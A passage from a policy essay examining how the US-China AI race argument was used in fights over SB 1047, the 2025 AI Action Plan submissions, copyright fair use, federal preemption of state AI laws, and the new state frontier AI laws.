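In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the bill would cover too many small developers. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. In June, Midha had similarly asked lawmakers to regulate misuse rather than the models themselves. Like Lofgren, Newsom wanted rules based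 on better evidence.

Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He did not mention China, and he used the word "race" only in reference to the "race to regulate" a young technology.

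Newsom was concerned about competition in general. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. Earlier in the year he had said that overregulation could put the state "in a perilous position". He may have meant losing ground to China, but the phrase fits losing companies to Texas at least as well.

Newsom may have had reasons for his veto that he did not state. Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely, and GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that Lofgren and other House Democrats had asked him to veto the bill. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, described the firm's campaign as a "winning crusade". The campaign may well have helped to defeat the bill, but it combined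 the China argument with half a dozen others, and the ones that appear in Newsom's message concern evidence and how models are used.

The legislature's votes aren't evidence that the China argument was decisive either. The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Opposition had grown since May, when the Senate passed an earlier version by 32 to 1, but large majorities had heard the warning about China and voted for the bill anyway. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models, SB 53. The China argument probably intensified the campaign against SB 1047 and gave members of Congress a national reason to intervene in a state matter, but there is little evidence that it did more. Its proponents never showed that the bill would have made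 America lose its lead.

### AB 1018 and automated decisions

In 2025 opponents used similar language against AB 1018, a California bill unrelated to frontier models. It would have required developers to test for discrimination in AI systems that helped make decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters, and required anyone using such a system to disclose it. The California Chamber of Commerce ran digital advertisements asking state officials to "Keep California leading the AI race", according to *The United States*, an article by SOMO, a research group that campaigns against corporate power. The bill's author then postponed the vote until 2026 to allow more consultation.

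SOMO's main source was Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a California nonprofit. She said technology companies always talk about the need to win the AI race, so that legislators come to see any safeguard as a hurdle. She estimated that a hundred lobbyists worked in the Capitol's rotunda in the last days of the session, and that half of them were there only to stop SB 1047.

The argument fits AB 1018 poorly. Testing a hiring tool for bias would not delay the training of a frontier model, and China would gain no military or strategic advantage if a California landlord had to disclose that software had screened a tenant. The slogan didn't name China, and voters could have taken it to mean a race with other states. SOMO's evidence that the slogan worked is also weak because it comes mostly from one advocate on the losing side. Insurers, advertisers and financial companies use automated decision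 systems and had joined the opposition, and legislators heard that the bill would make it harder to provide loans and health care. That much ordinary business lobbying could have delayed the bill without any talk of a race.

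## Submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI policy should be. Most of the leading American AI companies submitted responses, and several tied their requests directly to China. OpenAI made its most dramatic claim about China to support a request on copyright. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, does not address copyright.

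### The call for comments

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took comments on the plan from 6 February to 15 March. According to NITRD, the federal computing research office that helped run the consultation, the plan was supposed to protect American dominance and stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The administration had therefore linked dominance to lighter rules before anyone replied, so companies that promised to beat China if they were lightly regulated were partly repeating the administration's own position.

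The law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* gave an early count of the comments. At that point, the public could read only those that submitters had released themselves. In April, the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) announced the publication of the full set. NITRD puts the final total at 10,068, excluding duplicates and irrelevant comments.

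Just Security, an online law and policy journal, compared submissions from companies, think tanks, business groups and publishers, and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them. Not every submission concluded that America needed fewer rules. Mintz reported that an organisation of state legislators defended state AI laws for having created "expertise where little existed in government".

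### OpenAI's list of Chinese advantages

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's 15-page submission on 13 March. He listed four advantages that China has over America:

1. As an authoritarian state, it can quickly gather data, energy, engineers and the enormous sums it needs to develop its own chips.
2. Through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building and lending abroad, it can push countries that need infrastructure money to adopt Chinese AI.
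3. It benefits from "regulatory arbitrage", because American states are trying to pass their own AI laws, which are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.
4. It benefits from "copyright arbitrage", because Chinese developers are unlikely to respect copyright while American ones may have to.

The last two items are complaints about American law. Arbitrage usually means exploiting a difference between two markets or sets of rules, for instance by moving a business to the country with looser rules. Chinese developers don't have to do this to get the advantages Lehane described. They gain only if American rules significantly delay American companies or raise their costs, and he estimated neither effect.

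As with SB 1047, it is fair to point out that state laws are hard to enforce against Chinese companies. But the first item on the list makes this seem less important. If China's main strength is its ability to raise money and build power stations, it would keep that strength even if Congress abolished every state AI law.

### Relief from 781 bills

Lehane proposed an exchange to deal with the state laws. AI companies would tell the federal government about new capabilities and risks and test models at secure federal sites, all on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. In return, the companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" introduced in state legislatures that year.

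The figure of 781 makes the burden look larger than it was. It came from a news report and counted proposed bills, and most state bills never pass. The relief Lehane described later in the document was also narrower than readers might expect from that figure. Participating companies would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, and his only example was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. Lehane didn't name any state law in force that was slowing OpenAI down.

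He could reasonably have replied that companies plan years ahead and that the threat of fifty different laws is already a burden. But the exchange was lopsided, because the states would have lost the power to regulate the models and the federal government would have gained only what companies chose to give it. He didn't explain how much a company would have to share to qualify, or what would happen if federal testers found that a model was dangerous. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House couldn't have granted this request in the plan.

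### Exports, power and government contracts

OpenAI also used the race narrative to ask for markets, money and customers. Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule but move many more countries into the top one, where caps on computing power would no longer apply to them. China and its allies would stay in the bottom tier, cut off from American AI. He also wanted the US government to coordinate "global bans" on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips.

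The strategy does affect competition with China, since each country that builds on American systems is one that Chinese suppliers don't win. It is also a sales plan, and Lehane described it in business terms, comparing the "Total Addressable Market", the world minus China and its few allies, with the "Serviceable Addressable Market", the countries that would prefer to use democratic AI. One of his security conditions for data centres in the top tier was a ban on Chinese models that violate users' privacy. He had already accused DeepSeek, whose models are free, of putting its users' privacy at risk.

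On infrastructure, he warned that investors around the world had hundreds of billions of dollars waiting, and that the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if America was slow. He didn't cite a source for this. His requests included:

- tax credits, loans and government guarantees to buy computing power,
- a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up power lines, which can take ten years or more to complete,
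- special zones with faster permits, perhaps with a national security waiver from environmental review,
- priority for data centres in the supply of gas turbines and transformers, under a law written for defence production.

China is a relevant comparison for these requests because it can build power plants and grids quickly. Lehane also proposed requiring companies like his own to give "meaningful amounts" of computing power to public universities.

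Lehane's request on government purchasing has the weakest connection to competition with China. He wrote that China was progressing towards ambitious targets for AI in its public administration, security services and military, while adoption in American agencies was "unacceptably low". He blamed the federal security review for cloud services, which takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three for a commercial review. That delay is a good reason to fix the review whatever China does. He suggested a faster route with criteria that OpenAI would easily have met, such as being incorporated in America and having its own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test.

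### DeepSeek's R1 as evidence

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and let anyone download it. Lehane wrote that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but that it showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Other companies also cited R1, but for quite different purposes.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known. OpenAI's announcement supports this, describing the company's proposals as derived from the Economic Blueprint it had published on 13 January, a week before DeepSeek released R1 (OpenAI, 2025). The exception was copyright, where the announcement called the proposals "updates", but OpenAI had been defending its training as fair use since the *New York Times*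 sued it in December 2023.

In March 2024, Meta told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency studying open models, that open-source AI was the foundation of America's technological leadership (Meta, 2024). According to The Decoder, the company also warned that restricting open releases would let other countries take the lead. A year later, Meta could name a specific company instead of referring to "other countries".

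The release of a strong Chinese model that was free to download legitimately strengthened Meta's old request. Developers abroad who lost access to American open models would then have had a good substitute, so a restriction would have done less to keep the technology from spreading and more to push users to Chinese models.

DeepSeek's R1 is poor evidence for the requests about regulation. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), which summarizes Andreessen Horowitz's submission, said R1 showed how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" could slow American development and let others catch up. But DeepSeek caught up while neither Congress nor California had any rules for frontier models in force, so if anything, R1 shows that light regulation didn't protect the American lead.

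Anthropic used R1 to argue for more government involvement. Anthropic (2025) reported that R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons in its tests, even when the questions were openly malicious. The company didn't think R1 was itself a national security threat, but it wanted the government to be able to test later models quickly, including American ones.

One critic told GZERO Media (2025) that OpenAI felt threatened by DeepSeek's cheap and powerful open models and was using "the national security narrative to advance their commercial goals". Commercial interest is probably part of the explanation. But OpenAI could still have been right about how close DeepSeek had come, and a company can worry about a competitor for both commercial and patriotic reasons.

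### What the other companies asked for

Five other companies made requests that suited their businesses about as well as OpenAI's did, but they relied on the China argument to very different degrees. Platformer quoted Meta's submission, and Scale AI summarised its own. Google's is available in full as *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025).

| Company | What it said about China | Main requests | Fit with its business |
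|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard | No such controls; an executive order declaring that training is fair use | Close: it gives away its Llama models, and authors were suing it over their training |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Policy will decide whether America or "a foreign adversary like China" builds the most important AI | Federal leadership over the states; rules on harmful uses instead of on development; a clear right to train on copyrighted works; public computing power | Close: it invests in AI start-ups |
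| Scale AI | China uses AI more in government, and other countries may have to choose between Western and Chinese technology | More government use of AI; exports to allies; a review of existing export controls before any new ones, and better enforcement | Close: it sells to governments, including the Pentagon |
| Google | A growing share of American AI patents belongs to foreign entities, including Chinese ones | Preemption; fair use; lighter export rules; no liability for customers' misuse; easier challenges to bad patents | Close: it trains models and sells cloud computing abroad |
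| Anthropic | Smuggled chips would help China, and R1 shows why the government must test models | Government testing; tighter chip controls; better security at AI labs; 50 gigawatts of new power; more government purchasing | Mixed: power and contracts help it and chip controls hurt Chinese competitors, but testing would apply to its own models |

Google asked for most of what OpenAI did: preemption of state laws, fair use, faster permits and looser export rules. But it named China only in its passage on patents. Elsewhere it referred to a "global AI competition" and argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow development, that negotiating with copyright holders is slow and unpredictable, and that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. None of these arguments depends on China having an AI industry. OpenAI could also have made its requests without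 mentioning China, so its emphasis on China was a choice about how to persuade the Trump administration.

Andreessen Horowitz cited competition with China in arguing for both less regulation and more public spending. It repeated its objection to rules on how developers build models, and asked for a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give start-ups and researchers computing power and data. Perault (2025), in *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure*, tied this spending to China's "significant investments". The firm also argued that China's programmes to train data labellers are a competitive advantage that America should copy.

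Scale AI, a data-labelling company, made a related claim a few weeks later. Wang (2025) testified to a House committee in April that, at least from Scale's perspective, "China leads on data".

Anthropic went further than the others in asking for limits on sales to China. It wanted to stop exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Fortune (2025) described as designed for the Chinese market to get around existing controls. It also wanted to lower the limit on how many advanced chips a buyer in a middle-tier country could order without review, which was then 1,700 chips, or about $40 million worth. Under its proposal, countries at high risk of chip smuggling would have had to sign agreements with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips in a data centre.

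Anthropic was also the only one of the six to raise the possibility of compulsory safety testing. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, but it wanted the government first to build the capacity to find that evidence. Platformer's writer, whose partner works at Anthropic, thought the company was presenting its AI safety concerns as national security concerns to get them past an unreceptive administration, and he meant this fairly kindly. If he was right, Anthropic had noticed that officials listen differently once China comes up, as Andreessen told Joe Rogan in 2023, and was using this to argue for oversight.

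### What the administration adopted

The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. The plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" while competitors race to exploit the technology. The comparison below uses the copy of the plan's recommendations in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

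| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Limits on some federal AI funding for states whose rules may make it less effective; a review of conflicts with communications law | Partly adopted |
| Voluntary federal testing of frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Tests for national security risks, in partnership with developers | Adopted |
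| Protection from liability | OpenAI, Google | A review of Federal Trade Commission cases that may burden AI, but no legal shield | Partly adopted |
| Fair use for training | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Nothing | Ignored |
| Support for open models | Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Support for open models, with the decision to release left to developers | Adopted |
| More exports to friendly countries | OpenAI, Google, Scale AI | A programme to sell complete packages of American AI | Adopted |
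| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Location checks on chips, more enforcement, and new controls on parts of chipmaking machines; nothing on the H20 | Partly adopted |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Exclusions from environmental review, quicker permits and federal land | Adopted |
| Financial support or a national target for new power | OpenAI, Anthropic | No tax credits, purchase guarantees or 50-gigawatt target | Ignored |
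| More government use of AI | OpenAI, Google, Scale AI, Anthropic | Access to frontier models for all federal employees whose work could benefit, and a shared purchasing system | Adopted |
| Public computing power for researchers | Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Expansion of an existing pilot, but no new institute | Partly adopted |
| Easier patent challenges and visas for AI experts | Google | Nothing | Ignored |

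OpenAI's two requests based on "arbitrage" did worse than its requests about exports, permits and government purchasing. The administration wrote that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. Overriding state laws required an act of Congress, and the Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws at the start of the month. The administration adopted the voluntary cooperation Lehane had proposed but did not grant the legal protection companies were supposed to get in return.

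The administration cited China more to argue for building than to argue for deregulation. The section on energy contrasts stagnant American capacity with the rapid growth of China's grid, which is close to Lehane's first point. The section on red tape refers to American "global leadership" and describes AI as too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", but it doesn't mention China. The plan also discusses China as a source of censored models for the government to examine and as an influence on international standards for surveillance.

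The plan's treatment of open models was a clear win for Meta. Semafor noted that some policymakers had criticised the company after reports that Chinese researchers used Llama to develop military applications. Meta didn't mention this in its submission, according to Platformer. Open models may keep foreign developers on American technology, but Chinese developers can download them too. The administration accepted the argument for keeping foreign developers on American technology and let companies decide whether to release their models openly.

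A close match between a request and the plan is weak evidence that the request influenced it. Scale AI's *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) said that many of the plan's pillars "closely reflect" the company's recommendations, and Meta's Joel Kaplan called the plan "incredibly important", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares as Meta*. But several companies had asked for the same things, and the administration already wanted many of them. Platformer pointed out in March that officials had made their preferences plain before the comments came in. A hearing briefing from the House Science Committee (2026) described the plan as incorporating feedback from more than 10,000 comments, which can't be literally true because actors and AI companies had asked for opposite things.

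Trump signed three executive orders with the plan, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One sped up permits for data centres and another promoted AI exports, as the companies had wanted. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", matched none of the companies' main requests and came from the administration's own politics. In 2026, the export order led the U.S. Department of Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose packages of American AI for sale abroad.

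Personal access may have mattered more than anything in the submissions. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that senior White House officials and Republican aides regularly called the firm before any other outsider when they considered moves affecting AI companies. If so, the firm could make its case in those calls, and nobody can tell from the public documents whether the China argument persuaded the officials and aides.

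### Fair use and a race that is "effectively over"

OpenAI's most extreme claim about China concerned copyright. Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission or payment. Lehane argued that training a model qualifies because the model extracts patterns from books and articles to create something new, without eroding the commercial value of the originals. He wrote that if Chinese developers had "unfettered access to data" and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses".

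A company that loses a fair use case can still buy a licence, use works whose copyright has expired, or train on material whose owners agree. OpenAI itself had signed licensing deals with news publishers. The claim therefore depends on how much licences would cost and how long they would take to negotiate, and Lehane gave no figures. He also wrote that China probably already had access to "all the same data", so the disadvantage he feared would come entirely from American law rather than from an existing Chinese lead in data.

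OpenAI's position has better arguments behind it than the slogan. A large model learns from works with millions of owners, many of whom nobody could find to pay. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so a defeat in court could cost far more than a licence would have. And if Chinese developers copied everything anyway, restrictions would burden American firms while only partly protecting authors. Support for the position also came from outside the companies facing lawsuits. In his submission, *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, law professor Sag (2025) urged the government to "be ready to act" if courts ruled against fair use, and he connected broad copyright exceptions to American leadership.

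These points support some kind of exception or a workable licensing system, but they don't establish that America would lose the race without free use of everything. Platformer, whose author hosts a podcast for the *New York Times*, called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if companies had to pay.

More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, answered that AI companies could negotiate licences, as every other industry does. Two newspaper groups ran editorials against the companies' position. The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,000 media organisations, proposed collaborative licensing and clearer disclosure of how AI systems use news, according to Just Security. The publishers had an obvious interest in being paid, but their remedy would still give American companies the data.

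In May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in an advance version of the third part of its report on copyright and AI that some training would be fair use and some would not. In its view, companies went beyond fair use when they used vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing material, especially if they had obtained the works illegally. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now. The Trump administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared. The timing made many people suspect a connection, but it doesn't show that competition with China was the reason.

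Trump took the companies' side in his speech launching the Action Plan. He said nobody could expect an AI programme to succeed if it had to pay for every article or book it learned from, and that China wasn't doing so. This was almost the same China argument OpenAI had made. The speech did not change the law, and the plan made no recommendation on copyright. Even the executive order Meta had requested could not have bound judges in applying a statute.

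Judges had begun to rule on whether training AI on copyrighted material was fair use before OpenAI sent its submission. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that a legal research company had not made fair use of a competitor's material when it trained its search tool. The tool didn't generate text, so the ruling gave limited guidance on chatbots. In June, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced adequate evidence of harm to the market for their books, though he thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

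Courts, rather than the White House, therefore gave American companies much of the fair use protection that OpenAI had asked for. The rulings came from trial courts, so they don't bind other judges, and Chhabria disagreed with part of Alsup's reasoning.

Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion in September 2025, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Days earlier, it had announced raising $13 billion from investors. The settlement covered past piracy and included no licence for future training, so it doesn't establish what licensing all training material would cost. But it shows that a leading American developer could make a very large copyright payment and keep competing.

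None of the three judges based his decision on competition with China. The copyright statute requires courts to consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. The list isn't exhaustive, so a judge could in principle also weigh a national interest. Chhabria came closest when he considered the suggestion that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He called it "ridiculous", because companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from AI would find a way to pay for books if they needed them.

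## The attempt to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI requested relief from state laws, which only Congress could grant. Republican leaders tried twice that year to pass a law granting it but failed, so in December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. By the summer of 2026 the leading proposal in the House was a bipartisan bill that combined narrow preemption of state laws with safety rules for the largest developers. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois had passed their own frontier AI laws.

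### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, states could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use.

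The House proposed a moratorium rather than ordinary preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, explained that a moratorium suspends the states' power for a time and need not put federal rules in its place. Since Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier models, the House's version would have left them with no binding rules at either the state or federal level.

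The China argument was already in use when the House voted. In March, OpenAI had listed state AI laws among China's advantages, and two weeks before the vote Altman told the Senate that he wanted regulation "that does not slow us down". At most, this argument supports a ban on state rules for frontier models. The moratorium also covered automated decision systems, such as the hiring and housing software at issue in California's AB 1018, where the argument fits poorly. Ten years was also long by the industry's own forecasts. In January, Altman had told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, in which case the ban would have remained in force for years afterward.

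In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten the moratorium to five years. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise and proposed removing the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after what Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) called "significant media scrutiny and bipartisan opposition".

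Neither vote is a good measure of support for the moratorium. House members were voting on an enormous bill that was mostly about other things, and in the Senate even Cruz voted for removal after his compromise collapsed. Still, the moratorium's supporters couldn't keep it in a bill that needed only a simple majority in a Republican-controlled Senate.

### The defence bill and a conservative objection

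Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so lawmakers like to attach measures to it that would fail alone. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported that Republicans were again circulating language in November 2025 to block the enforcement of state AI laws. Trump backed the effort in a post, later quoted by WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free markets. He wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and not "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. His warning was a poor argument for another moratorium, because a moratorium would not have created a federal standard.

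The attempt failed in early December. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "a terrible provision" that "should remain OUT", according to WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, an NPR report. In *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, Whittaker, of the centrist think tank Third Way, called preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology. Republican states had been writing their own rules, and many of their representatives in Congress were reluctant to override them.

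The most direct conservative case against the China argument came from Autumn Dorsey, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation. In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) accepted that America was in a race and wanted it to win, but wrote that "China isn't going to beat us because they have less AI oversight." She thought the winner would be the country whose people actually used AI, and that China's government could order people to adopt it, while Americans had to be willing. She cited surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, and in which about three quarters of respondents said adequate regulation or similar assurances would make them more willing to trust AI. By her figures, only about 10% of American businesses had adopted AI.

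Dorsey wanted Congress to pass federal standards first and then override conflicting state laws. She objected to overriding state laws without replacing them, which she worried would leave families with no protection, particularly from chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for children.

Dorsey's evidence about trust is weaker than her point about sequence. People who tell a pollster that regulation would make them trust AI may not use it more once a law passes. Social media, her own example of a lightly regulated industry, spread extremely fast. The Chinese figure also measures opinion, so it doesn't fit well with her explanation that China compels adoption. And a country could lead in adoption while trailing at the frontier, and most people who talk about a race are worried about the frontier. Still, the fourth step of the China argument is a comparison of costs and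 benefits, and Dorsey identified a benefit of state rules that the argument's proponents usually leave out.

### The December order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, with Cruz beside him. "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi," he said at the ceremony, according to WBHM. "He says do it, and that's the end of that." This argument is about unity, whereas the usual complaint is that rules slow American companies down. A country can unite behind strict rules as well as loose ones, and a leader with that much power could also order companies to stop building AI. Taken literally, the remark supports a federal AI law of some kind, which Trump couldn't enact by himself.

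The published text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes America as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI but does not name China. It says companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" to win. Trump gave three objections to state laws: fifty different systems are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models; and some apply beyond the state's borders. Only the first objection has much to do with speed, and he did not estimate how much time companies were losing.

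The order gave federal officials several jobs:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole responsibility of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to deny the states concerned part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that did not pass conflicting AI laws or that agreed not to enforce them.
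- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which had to leave alone state laws on child safety, on most data centre matters and on the states' own use of AI.

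An order can do all of this because it is an instruction to the executive branch, but it can't cancel a state law. Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI* explained that only Congress can preempt state legislation, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wrote on X that an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action". State laws therefore stayed in force unless a court struck them down, and each of the administration's methods needed its own legal basis.

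The administration based its lawsuits on the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) reported that legal experts thought the order's reading of the Constitution was flimsy. John Bergmayer, the legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's rules on pork although they affected farmers in other states. A state AI law that applies equally to Californian and Texan developers looks similar to those rules.

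The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created with $42.45 billion. Trump's order concerned the "non-deployment" funds, which are left over once a state has paid for its networks. As Lawfare explained, the order relies on the parts of the statute on approving states' plans and how states use the money. Those provisions concern broadband, so a court might well question whether Congress authorised a condition about AI. The drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, because they told the Commerce Department to withhold money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

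The instruction to the FCC was the most relevant to the frontier laws, because those laws mostly require disclosure and reporting. But the FCC regulates communications, and its authority over AI developers is doubtful.

Adam Billen, vice president of Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, predicted that the order would make states hesitate to protect their residents even if judges overturned all of it. He told NPR that states would now "fear getting attacked directly by the Trump administration".

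### Colorado, Utah and Louisiana

The attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) announced the task force to Justice Department staff on 9 January and repeated the order's sentence about start-ups. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. This was apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

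The Colorado law, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, concerns discrimination by AI systems. The administration attacked it mainly as ideological. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that AI models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", in a post quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That objection isn't about the speed of AI development. The lawsuit still led Colorado to agree not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported.

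Pressure on legislators worked faster than litigation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's legislature, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. It failed in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House doesn't seem to have hurt him with voters. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had already said he would have preferred an order that did not bar state laws.

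Louisiana's AI bills came to a halt after the White House threatened the state's broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. A similar threat had worked in June 2025, when California assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew a bill that would have required internet providers to offer $15 plans. She said the new federal rules had put $1.86 billion at risk. Such a threat can succeed even if it would probably fail in court, because a state has to risk the money to find out.

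These are the clearest cases in which the campaign against state laws stopped legislation. The China argument contributed only indirectly, as a public justification for the order. The thought that they might lose the money could deter legislators in Louisiana even if they didn't believe that passing their bills would let China win the race.

### Three state laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois enacted AI laws despite the federal attempts to override such laws. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, between the two failed attempts in Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, days after Trump's order. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026.

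All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the laws in detail. The dates for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for the Illinois audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

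| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Duties beyond the shared ones | Protection for whistleblowers | Filings on ownership with a state agency | Protection for whistleblowers, filings on ownership, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
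| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |

The laws are milder than earlier proposals. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's requirements that developers take reasonable care before releasing a model and be able to shut it down. New York's legislature originally passed penalties ten times as high, and Hochul negotiated them down before she signed. Companies had opposed both bills on many grounds, so the China argument explains at most part of why they were weakened. But the third step of the argument was harder to apply to the three laws as enacted, because none of them makes a company wait for permission to train or release a model.

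### Fifty sets of rules

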